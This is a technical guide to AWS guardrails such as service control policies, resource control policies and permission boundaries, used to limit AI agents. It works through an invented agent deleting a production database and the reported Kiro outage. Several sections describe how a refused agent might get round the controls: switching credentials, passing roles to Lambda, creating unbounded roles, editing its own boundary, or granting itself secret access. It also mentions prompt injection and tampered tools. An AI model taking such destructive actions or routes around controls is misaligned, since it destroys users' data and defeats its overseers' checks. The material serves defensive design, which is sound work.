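# Organization-level cloud guardrails for AI agents

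## How a cloud decides whether to allow a request, and where a guardrail fits

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing power, storage and databases. Customers create, change and delete these resources by sending requests, and the provider checks each request against rules the customer has set. For most of the history of cloud computing, these requests came from engineers or from scripts they had written. Increasingly, they also come from AI agents, which are programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses a step, carries it out through a software tool and reads the result.

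An agent can do whatever its permissions allow, and people sometimes grant far more than they meant to. In cloud engineering, a guardrail limits what other permissions can allow but grants no access itself. Organization-level guardrails are set above or outside any single agent's permissions, so they can still work when someone sets those permissions incorrectly.

### One request, from the agent to the cloud and back

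Suppose an online retailer keeps live customer orders in a production database called orders-db. Its engineers test changes on a second database, the staging copy. The staging copy breaks, and an engineer sends an agent to repair it. The agent needs access only to the staging database, but the engineer mistakenly gives it an administrator role. The agent decides that the quickest repair is to delete the database and rebuild it, but it picks the wrong database and sends AWS a request to delete orders-db.

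The request names an action and a target. The action here is DeleteDBInstance, the deletion command in Amazon's managed database service. The agent signs the request with a credential, a key or token that proves which principal, or identity, is making it. A principal can be a user, a role, a service account or an agent identity. In AWS, a role is an identity with attached permissions that a person, program or agent can take on temporarily. When the agent takes on the administrator role, AWS issues it a temporary credential and then treats its requests as coming from a session of that role.

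How the agent gets that credential depends on where it runs. On a developer's own machine, according to an AWS security blog post about agents, the developer chooses the credential in a configuration file and often picks an existing personal administrator role. On a hosting service, whoever deploys the agent chooses its execution role in advance. Either way, if an agent and a person share a role, it is impossible to tell from the credential alone which of them sent a request.

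AWS has begun to change this with "IAM for agents", a preview it announced on 1 December 2026. IAM stands for Identity and Access Management, the AWS system for identities and permissions. 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, describes a scheme in which each running agent or program gets its own short-lived credential instead of a shared one. One type of token lasts at most one hour, and certificates last twelve hours by default. A separate identity makes an agent easier to trace and restrict. However, as KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out about the same preview, it does not narrow a role that is too broad.

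Once AWS has verified the signature, it has identified the principal and the account. An account is the AWS container for resources and permissions, most like a project in Google Cloud or a subscription in Azure. Companies with many accounts join them into an organization, which has one management account and any number of member accounts. They can group member accounts into organizational units (OUs), which can share policies. A role in one account has no access to another account's resources unless someone grants it. The invented company keeps staging and production in one member account, so an administrator role meant for staging work can reach orders-db.

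AWS then gathers the request's principal, action, target and region, along with details such as the time and network address, and compares them with the policies that apply. If the policies allow the request, AWS starts deleting the database and returns a confirmation. Otherwise, it returns an access-denied error. The agent reads either reply as text and uses it to choose its next step. After a refusal, it may well try to delete the database another way.

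All of this happens on the control plane, the interface for creating, changing and deleting cloud resources. The data plane is the interface for reading and writing the contents of those resources. An agent that opens an ordinary connection to orders-db, logs in with a database password and sends a command to drop every table is working on the data plane. The database software checks that command against its own list of users and rights, and the AWS policies that govern DeleteDBInstance do not apply. The company could lose every order while the database still existed as a cloud resource. The split is less clean for other services. In S3, Amazon's file storage service, AWS policies also govern reading and deleting individual files.

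### Allow, implicit deny and explicit deny

An AWS policy is a document made of statements. Each statement has an effect, either Allow or Deny, along with the actions and resources it covers and, optionally, conditions. The core of an administrator's policy is very short:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "*", "Resource": "*" }
```

The asterisks stand for every action and every resource.

AWS refuses a request that no policy allows, even if no policy forbids it. This is called an implicit deny. The exception in AWS (2025), the company's description of its evaluation logic, is the account's root user, the identity that comes with a new account and has full access by default. An explicit deny is a policy statement that forbids the request. It overrides every statement that allows the request, no matter who wrote it.

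The effect of an Allow statement depends on the type of policy that contains it. Identity-based policies, which administrators attach to a user or role, and resource-based policies, which they attach to the resource itself, both grant access. Within one account, a grant from either is usually enough. Other policies only cap the access that can be granted, so an Allow in one of them has no effect unless another policy grants the access. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the combined effect as an intersection, so when a user in a member account tries to act on a resource that has no policy of its own, the user's policies and the organization's caps must all allow the action.

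For a request within one account, the rule therefore simplifies to this. The request succeeds if no policy explicitly denies it and it lies in the intersection of every applicable cap with what identity or resource policies grant. In the notation of sets:

```
allowed = (identity grants ∪ resource grants) ∩ cap 1 ∩ cap 2 ∩ …  minus explicit denies
```

The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and ∩ keeps only what they have in common. Suppose an agent's role grants it permission to view, restart and delete databases, while a cap allows only view, restart and copy. The agent can view and restart databases, but it cannot delete them because the cap omits that action, and it cannot copy them because nothing grants it permission to.

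AWS checks policies in a fixed order. It first searches all of them for an explicit deny, and a single one blocks the request. It then checks the organization's two kinds of cap: resource control policies (RCPs), which limit what anyone can do to resources in member accounts, and service control policies (SCPs), which limit what principals in those accounts can do. Next, it checks the grants in the resource's policy and the identity's policies. It then checks the permission boundary, a cap on a single user or role, and finally the session policy, a further cap that a program can pass when it assumes a role.

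The formula leaves out some exceptions, one of which matters for guardrails. If a resource's own policy grants access to an individual user or role session in the same account, that grant takes effect even if a permission boundary or session policy doesn't allow the action. An explicit deny in the boundary still blocks it. This exception does not bypass SCPs or RCPs, because AWS checks them first. Another exception makes access stricter. A grant on the identity's side is not enough to use an encryption key or take on a role, because the resource's own policy must also allow the principal.

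### Why the deletion of orders-db succeeds

Suppose the invented company has set no caps and hasn't turned on deletion protection for the database. AWS checks for an explicit deny and finds none. No organization policy, permission boundary or session policy narrows the role's permissions. The administrator policy allows every action on every resource, including this one, so AWS deletes the production database.

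AWS applied the policies correctly. The instruction to repair staging exists only in the agent's prompt, which AWS does not use when it checks a request against the policies. An administrator's legitimate request to retire orders-db would match this one on every fact that AWS checks.

With the narrow role that the engineer meant to assign, the request would have met an implicit deny. Security engineers have long taught least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its task requires. It is good advice, but one mistake can still lead to the loss, because an implicit deny lasts only until someone adds an Allow. The engineer who picked the wrong role added the broadest Allow there is. AWS's *SEC03-BP05 Define permission guardrails for your organization* lists two common mistakes: assigning permissions by least privilege without capping what people can grant, and relying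 on the implicit deny in the belief that no policy will contain an unwanted Allow.

If a cap outside the role forbids deleting production databases, AWS refuses the deletion even though the administrator policy still allows everything. The deletion could go through only if someone misconfigured the role and someone also misconfigured or removed the cap. If different people control the role and the cap, that is much less likely than a single mistake.

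The case for a second limit predates AI agents, since a tired engineer with an administrator role can also delete the wrong database, but agents strengthen it. Organizations that give a human administrator a broad role rely on that person to recognize a production system and hesitate. AWS tells customers not to rely on this with agents and to expect that an agent may use any permission it holds. Its post describes several ways this could happen. A model may mistake production data for temporary files or wrongly conclude that something is unused. An outsider may plant instructions in text that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Someone may have tampered with an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol, and the altered tool then acts with the agent's credential. An agent can also send thousands of requests in seconds, which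 leaves little time for anyone to notice.

### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

A real case at Amazon resembles the invented one, though its cause is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's report. It says four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, carry out changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated such tools as an extension of their operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed approval from a second person, which such changes normally require.

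Amazon rejected the story the next day. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or a manual action. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a further explanation that the staff member involved had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorization before it acts. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and denied the newspaper's claim that a second similar event had affected AWS.

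The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon does not say in its published statement whether Kiro deleted and recreated anything, so that detail comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources, as does the 13-hour figure. Amazon does not deny in the statement that an agent was at work, and both sides agree that the permissions were too broad. They disagree about whether the agent or the permissions were the cause.

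That argument hardly matters for the design of guardrails. If Amazon is entirely right and the agent's part was incidental, the failure was still a role that permitted more than anyone intended, at a company that sells the system in which people configure roles. Careful configuration within a role can't protect against an error in that same role, so the check has to sit somewhere the error doesn't reach. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which puts a second person between a role and its use. A policy cap puts a rule there instead, and the rule applies at any hour and to every request, even when thousands arrive in a minute.

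Amazon has not published which requests the agent sent or what they removed, so it is unclear whether a cap would have prevented this interruption. Somebody would also have needed to forbid those actions beforehand, but engineers who maintain a service sometimes have good reason to delete and rebuild parts of it.

### What each control is attached to

A refused agent may try again with a different credential. A developer's machine often holds several, and an agent that can run shell commands can use any it finds. Whether a guardrail still applies depends on where administrators have attached it. A permission boundary belongs to one identity, and another identity may have none, whereas SCPs and RCPs cover whole accounts. A resource lock, best known from Azure, blocks deletion of a resource, or all changes to it, until someone removes the lock. An admission controller works inside Kubernetes,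 a widely used system for running applications on clusters of machines, and can reject a change after the cluster has checked permissions but before it stores the change. Separate accounts limit what a credential can reach.

| Control | Where it attaches | If the agent switches to another credential |
|---|---|---|
| Permission boundary | One user or role | Lapses, unless the new identity has a boundary too |
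| Service control policy | An account, an OU or the whole organization | Holds for every principal in the member accounts it covers, but not for outsiders |
| Resource control policy | An account, an OU or the whole organization | Holds for insiders and outsiders alike, for resources in the member accounts it covers and in services that support it |
| Resource lock | A resource or its container | Holds, unless the new identity may remove the lock and does so |
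| Admission controller | One Kubernetes cluster's API | Holds for the changes it checks in that cluster, but never sees requests to the cloud provider's own control plane |
| Separate account | The boundary around an account's resources | Holds, unless the new credential has access to the production account |

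## AWS service control policies and resource control policies

The retailer could have prevented the deletion of orders-db with a service control policy (SCP), which limits what principals in the organization's member accounts can do. Administrators write SCPs in almost the same language as ordinary AWS policies and attach them to an account, an organizational unit (OU) or the organization's root. This root is the top of the account tree and is unrelated to an account's root user. OUs can be nested up to five levels deep, and an SCP on an OU covers every account below it.

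Administrators normally manage SCPs from the management account, so an agent with an administrator role in an ordinary member account cannot detach them. The agent may still be able to escape them by removing the account from the organization, because the organization's SCPs then no longer apply to it. For that reason, the first SCP in Towards the Cloud's practitioner's guide denies the action organizations:LeaveOrganization.

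### How AWS combines SCPs

Every account has a path in the tree, which runs from the root through any OUs above the account to the account itself. According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, an Allow must be present at every level of that path, and a Deny at any level wins. When a user or role in a member account makes a request, the check works like this:

1. AWS gathers the SCPs from each level of the account's path.
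2. If any of them contains a Deny statement that matches the request, AWS refuses it.
3. Otherwise, AWS looks at each level for an Allow statement that matches. One matching SCP is enough for that level.
4. If even one level has no match, AWS refuses the request with an implicit deny.
5. If every level has a match, the request has cleared the SCPs. It still needs a grant from an identity or resource policy, and it must fit within any other caps.

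In set notation, the Allow statements form a union within each level and an intersection across levels:

```
level cap = what SCP 1 allows ∪ what SCP 2 allows ∪ …
SCP cap   = (root cap ∩ OU cap ∩ … ∩ account cap)  minus explicit denies at any level
```

A second Allow can therefore permit more actions at its own level, but it cannot restore anything that another level leaves out. In one of AWS's examples, the root has two SCPs. One allows IAM and EC2, the virtual machine service, and the other allows S3 and CloudWatch, the monitoring service. Accounts below the root can use only those four services, even though their OUs allow everything. In another example, the root denies S3 while a test OU allows only S3, so the account under that OU cannot use any service.

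When a company turns on SCPs, AWS attaches a ready-made SCP called FullAWSAccess to the root, every OU and every account, because otherwise this rule would block every request. FullAWSAccess contains the same statement as the administrator policy in the running example, but in an SCP the statement only sets the cap to "everything". Most companies leave it in place and add Deny statements. Others replace it with a list of permitted services, but some mistakenly leave FullAWSAccess attached at the same level. The list then has no effect, because the two policies together still allow everything.

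### The request to delete orders-db, level by level

Suppose the retailer's tree has three levels: the root, a Production OU, and a member account called shop that holds both orders-db and its staging copy. FullAWSAccess is present at all three. An administrator adds this SCP to the Production OU:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
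    "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:*:*:db:orders-db"
  }
}
```

The last line is the database's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), the identifier that AWS policies use for a resource, with asterisks that match any region and any account. When the agent asks to delete orders-db, AWS finds the Deny at the OU and refuses, despite the administrator policy. AWS would also refuse the same request from any other role in the shop account, or from the account's root user. The agent can still delete and rebuild the staging copy, which is what the engineer wanted.

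The rule is narrow, however. An agent that first renamed orders-db could then delete it, because the Deny matches only the old name.

Suppose an administrator tries to tighten the Production OU by detaching FullAWSAccess. AWS does not let anyone remove the last SCP from a level, so this mistake is possible only where another SCP is attached. The Deny policy described above meets that condition. Once FullAWSAccess is detached, the OU has only the Deny policy, which does not allow any actions.

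| | With FullAWSAccess at every level | After someone detaches it from the Production OU |
|---|---|---|
| Root allows | Everything | Everything |
| Production OU allows | Everything | Nothing |
| Shop account allows | Everything | Everything |
| Agent asks to delete orders-db | Explicit deny | Explicit deny |
| Agent asks to restart the staging copy | Passes the SCPs | Implicit deny |

The second configuration protects orders-db from deletion but also makes the account unmanageable. No user or role in it can restart a database, start a server or read a file from S3. The shop's software could still query orders-db over an open connection with a database password, since that is data-plane traffic, but any part of it that calls an AWS service would fail. Administrators outside the account have to restore the Allow. Towards the Cloud warns about this mistake in particular, and AWS calls the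 same omission at the root a critical misconfiguration because it blocks every member account.

The two cases produce different error messages. The error for the explicit deny ends "with an explicit deny in a service control policy", while the error for the missing Allow ends by stating that no service control policy allows the action. In January 2026, AWS began adding the responsible policy's identifier to some of these messages. An agent that reads the error can infer that another role in the same account will be refused too, but it may still try one.

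A mistake that removes restrictions is harder to notice than one that blocks access, because nothing breaks. If someone disables SCPs for the whole organization, AWS detaches all of them. Re-enabling SCPs restores only FullAWSAccess, so the Deny policies have no effect until an administrator reattaches them.

### What the new policy language and larger quotas made possible

Until September 2025, administrators could name particular resources or set conditions only in an SCP's Deny statements. AWS then added support for the full IAM policy language in SCPs (AWS, 2025). Allow statements can now include conditions, name individual resources and use NotAction, which matches every action except those listed. Both Allow and Deny statements can now use NotResource, which matches every resource except those listed. Wildcards can now appear anywhere in an action's name, not just alone or at the end.

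SCPs still lack the Principal and NotPrincipal elements, according to AWS's *SCP syntax*, so a rule that exempts one role has to identify that role in a condition. A leftover sentence on the same page still requires Allow statements to cover all resources, which contradicts the page's table.

For guardrails, the most useful addition is NotResource in Deny. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* illustrates it with Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for running AI models. To keep accounts to Amazon's own models, an administrator previously had to deny the models of each other developer by name and update the list whenever a new one appeared. Now one statement denies every model except Amazon's. The retailer could protect its databases in the same way:

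```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
  "NotResource": "arn:aws:rds:*:*:db:staging-*"
}
```

This rule forbids deleting any database whose name does not begin with "staging-". It protects new production databases as soon as they are created, whereas the earlier rule protected only orders-db. Engineers have to name staging databases consistently, because the rule blocks deletion of a staging database that lacks the prefix and does not protect a production database that has it by mistake.

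AWS is more cautious about the new options for Allow statements. It recommends one broad Allow and several targeted Denies, because a narrow Allow restricts nothing when a broader one at the same level overlaps it. An Allow with NotAction or NotResource can also allow actions and resources added later.

On 15 May 2026, AWS raised two SCP quotas (AWS, 2026). The root, an OU or an account can now have 10 SCPs attached instead of 5, and each SCP can hold 10,240 characters instead of 5,120. Together, the changes quadruple the policy text that can be attached at one level, from 25,600 characters to 102,400. Inherited SCPs do not count against the limit. AWS calculated that an organization with a root, one OU and one account could attach 15 SCPs in all under the old quotas. The same organization can now attach 30.

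Under the old limits, AWS re:Post's *How do I manage the SCP character size limit* advised customers who ran out of room to merge several SCPs into one or to rely on inheritance from higher in the tree. A merged policy is harder to review, and a rule moved up the tree applies to accounts that may not need it. With the larger quotas, the retailer can keep its database rule in a separate policy at the Production OU and spell out exceptions in full. The new quotas are still hard limits, which AWS does not raise on request. The AWS console removes extra spaces when it saves a policy, but a script that saves through the API has to remove them itself, or they count toward the limit.

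### Requests outside the reach of SCPs

Whether an SCP applies to a request depends on who makes it, and AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists the principals and tasks that are exempt. The most consequential exemption is for the management account, whose users and roles are not restricted by any SCP, even one attached at the root. If the retailer kept orders-db there and gave the agent an administrator role, the Deny would not apply to the agent, which could also edit the SCPs that protect every other account. Companies therefore have good reason to keep both databases and agents out of the management account. SCPs do apply to a member account that acts as a delegated administrator, meaning it manages an AWS service for the whole organization.

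SCPs also have no effect on service-linked roles, which AWS services use to do their own work in a customer's account. AWS defines these roles' permissions, and the customer cannot edit them. An agent cannot assume such a role, but it can sometimes cause a service to act under one. For example, EC2 Auto Scaling adds and removes virtual machines through a service-linked role. If an SCP forbids the agent to terminate machines, the agent can still ask Auto Scaling to shrink a group to zero, and Auto Scaling will terminate the machines under its exempt role. SCPs do apply to the agent's request to shrink the group, so a policy meant to prevent a destructive outcome has to deny the requests that trigger it as well as the action that carries it out.

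Principals from outside the organization are exempt too, even when they act on resources inside it. AWS service principals are also exempt. These are the identities that services such as CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, use to make their own requests. AWS's *Perimeter overview* mentions service principals alongside service-linked roles. The remaining exemptions are minor and include signing up for a support plan as the root user and tasks in a few services such as Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs.

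### When an agent hands a role to another service

If an agent with an administrator role is refused, it might get another service to do the work. It could write a small program that deletes orders-db, load it into AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, and give the program a different role from the same account. AWS calls this last step passing a role, and it is a known way around limits on a single identity. AWS gives the example of a user, Alice, who isn't allowed to access S3 but can pass a role that is, so she can have a service use S3 for her.

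The maneuver does not get past an SCP. A principal can pass a role only to a service in the role's own account, so the program in Lambda runs with a role that belongs to the shop account. When the program sends a request to delete orders-db, the principal is a session of that role. AWS's *Processing the request context* lists only two exceptions to the SCP cap, principals in the management account and service-linked roles, and an ordinary role passed to a service is neither. AWS therefore applies the same SCPs to the program's request as to the agent's, and the Deny at the Production OU blocks both.

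When a service acts for a caller without using a role of its own, it sometimes sends the next request under the caller's identity. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) gives the example of an encrypted file in S3. When a role downloads the file, S3 sends a decryption request to the encryption service, which checks the permissions of the role that started the download. Going through an intermediary therefore gives the caller no extra permissions.

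CloudFormation creates and deletes groups of resources from a template. AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation* explains that it assumes a role if the user supplies one and otherwise uses the caller's permissions. If a template had created orders-db and the agent asked CloudFormation to delete the whole group, the request to delete the database would come from an ordinary role in the shop account in both cases, so the SCP would block it.

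Someone investigating such an attempt will find no log entry for passing the role, because that is a permission and not a separate request. The log entry for the Lambda function's creation records which role the function received.

### Resource control policies

Suppose the retailer also exports orders-db every night to an S3 bucket (a container for files) called orders-exports. The bucket's policy lets a contractor's AWS account manage the files, and the contractor runs an agent that decides to delete old ones. The retailer's SCPs do not apply, because the contractor's role belongs to an account outside the organization.

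A resource control policy (RCP) closes this gap, because it caps access to the resource whoever asks. When AWS (2024) introduced RCPs, its example was a rule that no principal outside the organization can reach the organization's S3 buckets, whatever the individual bucket policies permit. For the exports, the retailer could go further and forbid deletion by anyone:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
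  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteObjectVersion"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::orders-exports/*"
  }
}
```

AWS checks the RCPs at every level from the organization root to the account that owns the bucket, and a Deny at any level blocks the request. The Deny applies to both the contractor's agent and the retailer's own agent.

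| Principal that asks to delete a file in orders-exports | Do the retailer's SCPs apply? | Do its RCPs apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A role in the shop account, or its root user | Yes | Yes |
| A role in the management account | No | Yes |
| A role in the contractor's account | No | Yes |
| An AWS service principal | No | Yes |
| A service-linked role | No | No |

With RCPs, customers cannot accidentally block access by leaving out an Allow statement, because AWS attaches a policy called RCPFullAWSAccess at every level and, according to AWS's *RCP evaluation*, nobody can detach it. Customers can write only Deny statements. AWS's *RCP syntax* also requires each statement to name the service it restricts and to apply to every principal, so exceptions for particular callers go into conditions. Customers have less room than with SCPs, since each level can have only five RCPs of up to 5,120 characters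 each, and RCPFullAWSAccess counts as one of the five.

An overly broad Deny can still block legitimate requests. Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a guide from a cloud security vendor, describes a problem with the popular rule that denies S3 access to anyone without the organization's ID. Requests from AWS service principals don't carry that ID, so the rule also stops CloudTrail from writing its logs. The usual fix is to exempt requests a service makes on behalf of an account in the organization. AWS records that relationship in a separate field.

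RCPs do not protect resources in the management account or restrict the encryption keys that AWS manages for its customers. They also cover only some AWS services, although the list has grown quickly. It started with five in November 2024: S3, the encryption-key service KMS, the queue service SQS, Secrets Manager and the Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials. AWS (2025) added two more in June 2025. The list of supported services in a July 2026 copy of AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* has 25 entries, and Native counted 44 in August. By October, AWS listed 62 in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centers whose coverage may differ from that of other regions.

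The October list includes several databases, such as DynamoDB and Aurora DSQL, but not Amazon RDS, which runs orders-db. No RCP can therefore stop the request to delete orders-db. Lambda, Bedrock, EC2 itself and the notification service SNS are also missing from the list.

The gap matters less for orders-db because, as Native points out, RDS databases have no resource-based policy. The retailer therefore can't let an outsider delete one directly, as it could with a bucket policy. An outsider must first assume a role in the shop account, and the SCP then applies because the principal is a role session in a member account. An RCP on the Security Token Service can also stop outsiders from assuming the role.

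### Declarative policies

SCPs and RCPs do not apply to service-linked roles, and both depend on someone naming the right actions. In December 2024, AWS introduced declarative policies for cases where a company wants a setting to stay fixed regardless of which request might change it. An administrator declares the setting once for the organization, an OU or an account, and the service maintains it. AWS's *Declarative policies* explains that the service enforces the setting in its control plane rather than by checking each request, so the setting also applies to service-linked roles and stays in force when AWS adds new actions.

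Suppose the agent cannot connect to the staging copy and decides to open the shop account's private network to the internet. An SCP would have to deny every action that could contribute to this. A declarative policy can instead block internet traffic through the network's gateways, and the block stays in force whatever else the agent changes in the network. In AWS's launch announcement, *Simplify governance with declarative policies*, an engineer at the South African bank ABSA says that under its earlier controls the bank had to create an exception for every new action or feature. This is a customer endorsement, but a control that lists actions does need updating as new ones are added.

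Administrators can also write the error message that appears when a declarative policy blocks a change. SCPs and RCPs do not have this option. The feature was meant for people, who can follow a link to an internal help page. An agent reads the same text, so administrators could use the message to tell it to stop and ask an engineer.

Attaching a declarative policy does not delete existing resources, and detaching it returns the setting to its earlier state. The first settings covered virtual machines, their disks and private networks. They control, for example, which machine images an account may use and whether it can share disk snapshots publicly. AWS now uses "declarative policies" for a wider family that includes policies for S3, Bedrock and backups. None of the types AWS lists blocks the deletion of an RDS database. The closest is a backup policy, which can impose a backup schedule across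 accounts and so leave a copy from which to restore orders-db.

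## Permission boundaries on individual roles

An SCP restricts everyone in the shop account, including engineers who sometimes have good reason to change production. The retailer may want a tighter limit for the agent alone. A permission boundary, which AWS spells "permissions boundary", caps the permissions of a single user or role. An administrator sets it by attaching an ordinary managed policy, which AWS stores separately under its own ARN, as the role's boundary. The policy's Allow statements then limit what the role can do without granting it any permissions. A role can have only one boundary, and service-linked roles cannot have one.

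### How a boundary and a role's policies combine

According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a role can perform only the actions that both its identity-based policies and its boundary allow. Suppose the retailer creates a role called agent-staging for repair work and gives it this boundary:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["rds:RebootDBInstance", "rds:DeleteDBInstance"],
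      "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:*:*:db:staging-*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "cloudwatch:GetMetricData",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

An engineer then attaches AdministratorAccess, AWS's ready-made administrator policy, to agent-staging by mistake. The role's permissions work out as follows:

```
policies  = { every action on every resource }
boundary  = { restart staging, delete staging, read metrics }
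effective = policies ∩ boundary
          = { restart staging, delete staging, read metrics }
```

When the agent asks to delete orders-db, the administrator policy allows it but the boundary has no matching Allow, so AWS denies the request with an implicit deny. The boundary doesn't allow renaming either, so the agent cannot rename the database and then delete it, as it could under an SCP that denied deletion only for the name orders-db.

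A policy and a boundary can also have no actions in common. In one of AWS's examples, a user named Shirley has a boundary that covers S3, CloudWatch and EC2, but her only policy allows her to create IAM users, so she can do nothing.

Some companies deliberately combine a broad policy with a boundary. The template in AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* attaches AdministratorAccess to a role that CloudFormation uses for deployments, with the boundary limiting what the role can do.

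### Letting an agent create roles

The boundary on agent-staging allows no IAM actions, so the agent can't use that role to change the boundary or create other roles. But an agent that deploys software may need to create roles, because a program running in Lambda needs one to reach other services. Without a further limit, the agent could create a second role with administrator permissions and no boundary, assume it, and delete orders-db.

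Companies had the same problem with human developers. AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* explains that central teams used to create every role themselves, which became a bottleneck as the number of applications grew. With boundaries, a central team can let developers create roles on the condition that each new role has an approved boundary. For a deployment agent, the retailer could put this statement in a policy called AgentBoundary and set that policy as the agent's boundary:

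```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "iam:CreateRole",
    "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
    "iam:PutRolePolicy",
    "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary"
  ],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/app/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "iam:PermissionsBoundary": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentBoundary"
    }
  }
}
```

The condition's effect depends slightly on the action. To create a role, the agent has to name AgentBoundary as the new role's boundary. The next two actions add permissions to an existing role, and the agent can use them only on a role that already has AgentBoundary, so it can't turn an old role without a boundary into an administrator. The last action sets a role's boundary, and the agent can set it only to AgentBoundary.

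Because the policy refers to itself, every role the agent creates has the same maximum permissions as the agent, and so does any role that those roles create. AWS's deployment template uses this design. AWS's documentation also gives an example with two different boundaries, in which an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create users. AWS refuses Zhang's request to create a user until he selects the required boundary. He gives the new user, Nikhil, a policy with full IAM access, but the boundary still prevents Nikhil from creating users. Zhang's own boundary excludes S3, but the one for new users includes it. AWS notes that María is in effect trusting Zhang with S3, since he can create a user who has the S3 access he lacks.

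The condition that requires a developer to attach a permissions boundary to new roles is safer in the developer's own boundary than in their ordinary permissions policy. *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* puts it in the permissions policy in its sample. If someone also attaches AdministratorAccess, which has no such condition, the developer can create roles without a boundary. If the condition is in the developer's own boundary, it still applies.

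### Protecting the boundary from changes

An agent that manages roles and policies might also try to change its own boundary. AWS keeps several versions of a managed policy and enforces the one marked as the default, so an edit can take the form of a new version or a return to an old one. María's policies deny Zhang the actions that would weaken a boundary. These are the equivalents for an agent's role:

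| Denied action | What the agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary | Remove the boundary from its role, so that the administrator policy applies in full |
| iam:CreatePolicyVersion | Write a looser version of the boundary policy |
| iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion | Make an older, looser version the default |
| iam:DeletePolicyVersion | Delete earlier versions that administrators may want to restore |
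| iam:DeletePolicy | Delete the boundary policy itself |

The first Deny should cover all roles. The other four need to cover only the boundary policy, so that the agent can still manage policies for its own applications. AWS's sample for developers omits DeletePolicy and instead denies DetachRolePolicy on the boundary policy's ARN. That line has no effect because DetachRolePolicy applies to roles, not policies, according to AWS's reference list of IAM actions. DetachRolePolicy also doesn't remove a boundary, which takes a separate action.

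The same list shows that some actions, including iam:PassRole, do not support the iam:PermissionsBoundary condition. An agent that can pass any role could use a Lambda program to delete orders-db under an old role that has no boundary. An SCP would still block that request, but the agent's boundary would not. The retailer can prevent this by allowing the agent to pass only roles under the app/ path, provided that all of them have the boundary.

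The condition also doesn't restrict the creation of access keys, which are long-lived credentials for IAM users. An agent that can create a key for an administrator's user can act as that administrator. María's policy prevents Zhang from creating a key for her user, but not for other administrators in the account.

A third action, iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy, changes who may assume a role. It does support the condition, but AWS's deployment template allows the action on every role under app/ without requiring the condition. If an older role there has no boundary, someone using the template could give themselves access to that role.

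AWS has since added role manager, which creates roles from templates and takes each role's boundary from its template. AWS's *Manage access to role manager* explains that the feature checks the caller's permission for each underlying action, including iam:CreateRole, so the boundary condition should apply there too.

### Grants that a boundary does not limit

Some resource policies can grant access that a boundary leaves out. The result depends on how the policy identifies the principal, and two of the forms look much alike:

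```
arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-staging
arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/agent-staging/repair-42
```

The first line names the role, and the second names one session of it. If a resource policy in the same account grants access to the role, the boundary still limits the grant. If the policy grants access to the session instead, AWS applies the grant directly, even if the boundary does not allow the action. The same is true of a grant to an IAM user, or a grant to every principal that a condition then narrows to the role's ARN.

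An explicit deny in a permission boundary overrides access granted by a resource's own policy. In AWS's example, Nikhil's boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs, so he can't open it even if the bucket's policy allows him by name. The boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys, so a policy on a secret can let him read it.

The agent can't use this to delete orders-db, because RDS databases have no resource policies. But if the database password is in Secrets Manager and the secret's policy names the agent's session, the agent can read the password, log in to orders-db and drop every table. An agent that is allowed to edit resource policies could write such a grant for its own session. The retailer should therefore add explicit Deny statements for production secrets and files to the boundary, as well as leaving them out of the Allow statements.

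Adding a boundary can also cut off access unexpectedly. Some resource policies use a Deny with NotPrincipal to block everyone except a named user or role. That Deny always blocks a principal with a boundary, even if the policy names it as an exception. AWS advises administrators to replace NotPrincipal with a condition on the principal's ARN.

### Session policies

A boundary applies every time someone uses the role, but the agent may need different permissions from one step to the next. A program can narrow the role's permissions for a single session by passing a session policy when it assumes the role. The session can do only what the role's policies, the role's boundary and the session policy all allow. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the example of a role that can read, write and delete files in a bucket called productionapp.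 A session policy that omits s3:DeleteObject limits the session to reading and writing those files.

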